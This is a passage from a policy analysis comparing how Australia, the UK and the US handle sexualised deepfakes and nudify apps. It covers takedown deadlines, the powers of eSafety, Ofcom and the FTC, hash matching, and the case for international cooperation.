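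However, people who sell sexual images are also targets of this abuse. One perpetrator in the study described up to 20 members of an online group editing and sharing pictures from a woman's OnlyFans account. The group decided she was "fair game" because she had posted the pictures herself. Scarlet Alliance, the sex workers' organisation, found the 2024 deepfake bill too reactive and wanted a proactive framework to stop the abuse from happening. Any screening rule should therefore come with a quick way for performers to challenge a wrongful removal. The draft already lets eSafety require certain kinds of service, which could include pornography sites, to have complaint and dispute processes.

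Another objection is that many tools are beyond Australia's reach. A nudify site can operate from overseas under a new name each month, and users can get around a block with a virtual private network. Open-source software is even harder to control, because once someone has downloaded it, there may be no company to send a notice to.

Some lawmakers would therefore penalise users. The independent MP Kate Chaney proposed a law against downloading tools for making deepfake sexual content, with up to 15 years in prison, according to The Nightly. Flynn and colleagues see merit in governments exploring offences of creating and possessing sexualised deepfakes, which would also apply to someone making them alone on a laptop. But their case for removing apps holds if enough casual users give up when the first page of search results no longer offers an easy option, even if some tools remain available.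 Nobody has yet measured how many would give up.

It is also difficult to check whether companies are doing what they promise. In a statement marking ten years as Commissioner, Inman Grant said that company policies and assurances cannot show whether safeguards work, and that regulators need the power and skills to examine the systems themselves, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*. This is a serious problem for a duty that relies on companies writing their own risk assessments.

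By the time the Senate committee reported in November, the bill had gained schemes for access to platform data and provisions on "sock puppet" identities, fake accounts that an investigator can use to see what a service does. An investigator can easily do a basic check of a nudify app by uploading a test picture and seeing what comes back. Advertising is harder to check because a platform shows different advertisements to different people. Flynn and colleagues want more research on who sees advertisements for these tools and where, and access to the platforms' data would make that research much easier.

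## How does Flynn compare Australia with the UK and the US, and does the comparison still hold?

Flynn and her co-authors compared the three countries in their April 2024 article for Monash Lens. They wrote that Australia had "led the way" in criminalising image-based abuse, and pointed to eSafety's power to compel removal. In the UK, the Online Safety Act 2023 had made it a crime to share, or threaten to share, a sexualised deepfake of an adult, but not to create one. The US had no national law against creating or sharing sexualised deepfakes of adults. Some states banned sharing them, and at least three (Hawaii, Louisiana and Texas) had extended their laws to cover creating them.

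The comparison was less flattering to Australia than it sounds. It appeared under the heading "Global shortcomings", and outside Victoria, Australian law had much the same gap on creation as British law. The authors mostly compared criminal laws. They praised eSafety's powers but did not mention Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, even though the 2023 Act had put it in charge of supervising online services.

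The 2025 interview paper also treats Australia as a leader, and Flynn and colleagues gave Australia's criminal laws and eSafety's powers as reasons for doing the study there. But all the interviews took place in Australia, so they can't show whether victims there do better than victims elsewhere. The 2024 article announced a larger project on victims and perpetrators in all three countries, which may allow that comparison.

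### New crimes in the UK and the US

Flynn's description of UK law was accurate in 2024 but is now out of date for England and Wales, where it is an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act* gives 6 February 2026 as the date the new law took effect. Attitudes there have changed quickly. Flynn and colleagues note that before 2023, the justification for leaving sexualised deepfakes out of the law was that a fake image did less harm than a real one.

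A second UK law, the Crime and Policing Act 2026, now makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a tool for generating fake intimate images, according to the UK government's factsheet of the same name. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), a law firm's guide, adds that companies as well as individuals can commit this offence. Australia's September draft relied on removal and blocking instead. The UK has gone further than Australia on tools, in the direction Flynn and colleagues want.

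The Act also lets courts order an offender to delete the images after a conviction, and a court must give reasons if it decides not to. Australia still has an advantage here, because eSafety can direct someone to delete an image without waiting for a criminal case.

The Take It Down Act became US law on 19 May 2025. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, explain that it bans "knowingly publishing" intimate images without consent, whether real or synthetic. Flynn's statement that the US had no national law against sharing sexualised deepfakes is therefore out of date. But because the new crime is publishing, it doesn't cover someone who makes a deepfake of an adult and keeps it private, though another law, such as a state creation offence, might.

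Flynn's claim that Tasmania is an exception on sharing is also out of date, because the federal offence that Parliament passed later in 2024 covers sharing by phone or internet anywhere in Australia.

### How fast must a platform remove an image?

In April 2024, neither the UK nor the US had a national deadline for platforms to remove these images. The US now has one, and the UK has legislated for one.

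The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the American takedown deadline. According to the FTC (2026), platforms had until 19 May 2026 to give people a way to request removal. They must take down an intimate image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) says the duty covers websites, apps and online services that let users post material, and that each violation carries a civil penalty of US$53,088. State takedown laws still apply alongside the federal one, according to the National Law Review.

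The UK government proposed its own 48-hour limit in February 2026, with fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue or blocking in the UK for platforms that fail to act. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) describes the version that ministers put to Parliament in March. The person shown in an image, or someone acting for her, sends the platform a report. It must contain:

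- a declaration that the material is an intimate image shared without consent
- a declaration that she is the person shown or that the sender is acting for her
- enough information for the platform to find it
- contact details

The platform can refuse if it thinks the image doesn't meet the legal definition or the person reporting it has no right to do so. Otherwise, its systems should remove the image and anything "substantially the same" within 48 hours. Search engines have a matching duty to stop people finding the image through them, so a victim can go to them directly. Under Australia's September draft, she would have to go through eSafety first.

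However, the UK's 48-hour duty only requires a company to use proportionate systems designed to meet the deadline, so a platform that misses the deadline for one image has not necessarily broken the law. An Australian removal notice, by contrast, requires the recipient to take all reasonable steps to remove a particular image.

It is also unclear when British victims will be able to rely on the 48-hour limit. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) says the Act took effect on 29 June 2026, but parts of a large Act often start later. In September, Ofcom (2026) promised to consult by the end of the year on changing its codes of practice to reflect the new rule. Ferguson's *Ofcom consults on forcing tech firms to remove non-consensual intimate images* (2026) reports that the consultation had opened by 25 November.

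### One image or a whole company

The bigger difference between Australia and the UK is that eSafety can take one person's complaint about one image and pursue the person who posted it, the platform and the hosting company. Ofcom describes its job under the 2023 Act as making sure companies have effective systems to protect users. It accepts complaints about online services, but the new takedown reports go to the company.

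Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026), for example, covers hash matching for intimate images. A hash is a digital fingerprint of an image. A service compares the hashes of new uploads with those of images people have already reported, and can then stop the same picture, including a deepfake, from spreading again. The charity SWGfL runs a hash database, StopNCII.org, and victims can create the hash on their own devices without handing over the picture.

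Ofcom expected the services covered by its new measures to use hash matching, or something equally effective, from 30 September 2026. By late October it had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two adult services, which it did not name. Several others were already adopting the StopNCII system. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its global revenue, twice the maximum Australia's government agreed for breaches of its digital duty of care.

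A UK minister told Parliament on 1 June 2026 that the aim was to prevent repeat uploads at scale "rather than relying on case-by-case takedown", according to Parallel Parliament (2026). This is an advantage over an Australian removal notice, which doesn't cover later uploads. Hash matching may catch those uploads before the victim knows about them.

Hash matching only works on images already in the database. A man with a nudify app can make a new fake of the same woman in seconds, and the new picture will have a different fingerprint. Ofcom is focusing on instant messaging as well as adult sites, but end-to-end encryption hinders hash matching unless the check happens on the user's phone. Flynn and her co-authors had already pointed to WhatsApp as a difficulty in 2024.

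Clare McGlynn, later an expert witness in the Rotondo case, thought the UK had chosen the weaker model in the draft that became the 2023 Act. She told Parliament in *Written evidence submitted by Professor Clare McGlynn* that the plans failed to match the "victim-focused powers" of eSafety and its New Zealand counterpart, Netsafe, which could order the removal of harmful material and start civil action against the people responsible. She argued that the UK would be "watching, waiting and hoping" that companies followed codes of practice.

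In Australia, Noelle Martin and the Australian Human Rights Commission made almost the opposite complaint, that removing material after it is posted does too little to prevent the abuse. The duty the statutory review recommended is closer to the British approach.

Both sides had a point, and each country has since borrowed from the other's model. The UK has added a removal deadline, which partly answers McGlynn, although victims must still rely on the company to decide first. Australia has passed a digital duty of care, which has not yet taken effect. The EU's Digital Services Act also regulates systems, requiring the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks of gender-based violence.

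Flynn's position draws on both models. In the 2024 article, she and her co-authors also wanted developers, platforms and websites to ensure safety by design. A regulator that handles one image at a time can do little to achieve that.

### The same deepfake in three countries

Suppose a man posts a sexualised deepfake of a former colleague on a large social platform and on a small overseas pornography site. Her options depend on whether she lives in Australia, the UK or the US.

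| | Perth | Leeds | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom she contacts | eSafety, or the platform itself | The platform, and search engines | The platform |
| What she can ask for | Removal of the image she identifies | Removal of the image and substantially similar copies | Removal of the image and known identical copies |
| How fast | Within 24 hours of eSafety's removal notice, unless eSafety allows longer | Within 48 hours of her report, once the duty applies | Within 48 hours of a valid request |
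| If the large platform refuses | eSafety can order removal and go to court | She can complain to Ofcom, which can investigate the company | She can complain to the FTC, which can investigate the company |
| If the small site ignores her | eSafety can send a notice to the site's hosting company | Ofcom can investigate, and the site could face a fine or blocking in the UK | The FTC can seek penalties but may struggle to collect them |

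On the large platform, the woman in Chicago may well get the quickest result, even though her deadline is twice as long as the Australian one. Her 48 hours start when the platform receives a valid request, while the 24 hours in Perth start only when eSafety gives a formal notice, which it rarely does. The informal route can still be fast, but it sets no legal deadline for the platform.

The woman in Perth is better off if the platform refuses her request. If it decides that the picture isn't explicit enough, eSafety can look at the image, reach its own view and order the platform to remove it. In Leeds, the platform is entitled to refuse a report on this ground, and Ofcom's main response would be to examine how the company handles such reports in general. If Ofcom formally finds against a company, it can impose requirements about intimate images, and Osborne Clarke explains that ignoring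 them is a crime. That could be a powerful threat, but an investigation takes far longer than 48 hours. The woman in Chicago can report the platform at TakeItDown.ftc.gov, the FTC's complaints website. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) also tells platforms to make requests easy to track, for example by numbering them, which would help her prove that the company ignored her.

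One argument for letting the company decide first is that it can act without waiting for an official. But someone could send false reports to get lawful pictures removed, including those of sex workers. The UK government kept the option of requiring more evidence or further declarations if people misuse the reports. eSafety assesses each complaint, which takes longer but provides some protection against false reports.

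None of the three women can count on getting the picture off the small site, because an anonymous operator can ignore the FTC and Ofcom as easily as eSafety. eSafety's notice to the hosting company is probably the most useful tool for removing the picture itself, but Ofcom has more leverage over whether people in Britain can see the site. According to Ofcom, several services have already blocked UK visitors themselves. A block like that could make a big difference to the woman in Leeds, since her family and colleagues would no longer come across the picture easily. But people abroad could still open the site.

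Flynn's main claim therefore holds in a narrower form. Australia is no longer unusual in requiring platforms to remove sexualised deepfakes, and the UK is ahead of it in criminalising nudify apps. Australia's remaining advantage is a regulator that can take up an individual victim's case and pursue it beyond the platform.

### Could countries regulate the tools together?

Flynn and colleagues want countries to work together on how deepfake tools are made available, searched for and advertised. The 2024 article similarly called for a global approach, but neither piece sets out what an agreement would contain or who would run it.

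The new national laws strengthen the case for international cooperation, because a nudify service that withdraws from Australia or a website that blocks British visitors can still operate elsewhere. A man in a country with no ban can still use such a service on a photograph of a woman in Leeds or Perth and post the result where her friends will see it. The UK's new offence could deter a developer who lives in Britain, but police would need another country's help to reach one who lives abroad.

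A full treaty might take years, and countries disagree about how far to regulate online speech. They could start smaller, for example by sharing lists of nudify apps, so that an app store that removes one in Australia has to consider removing it in Britain too. Both countries now have laws aimed at these tools, so they would not first have to agree on whether the apps should be legal.
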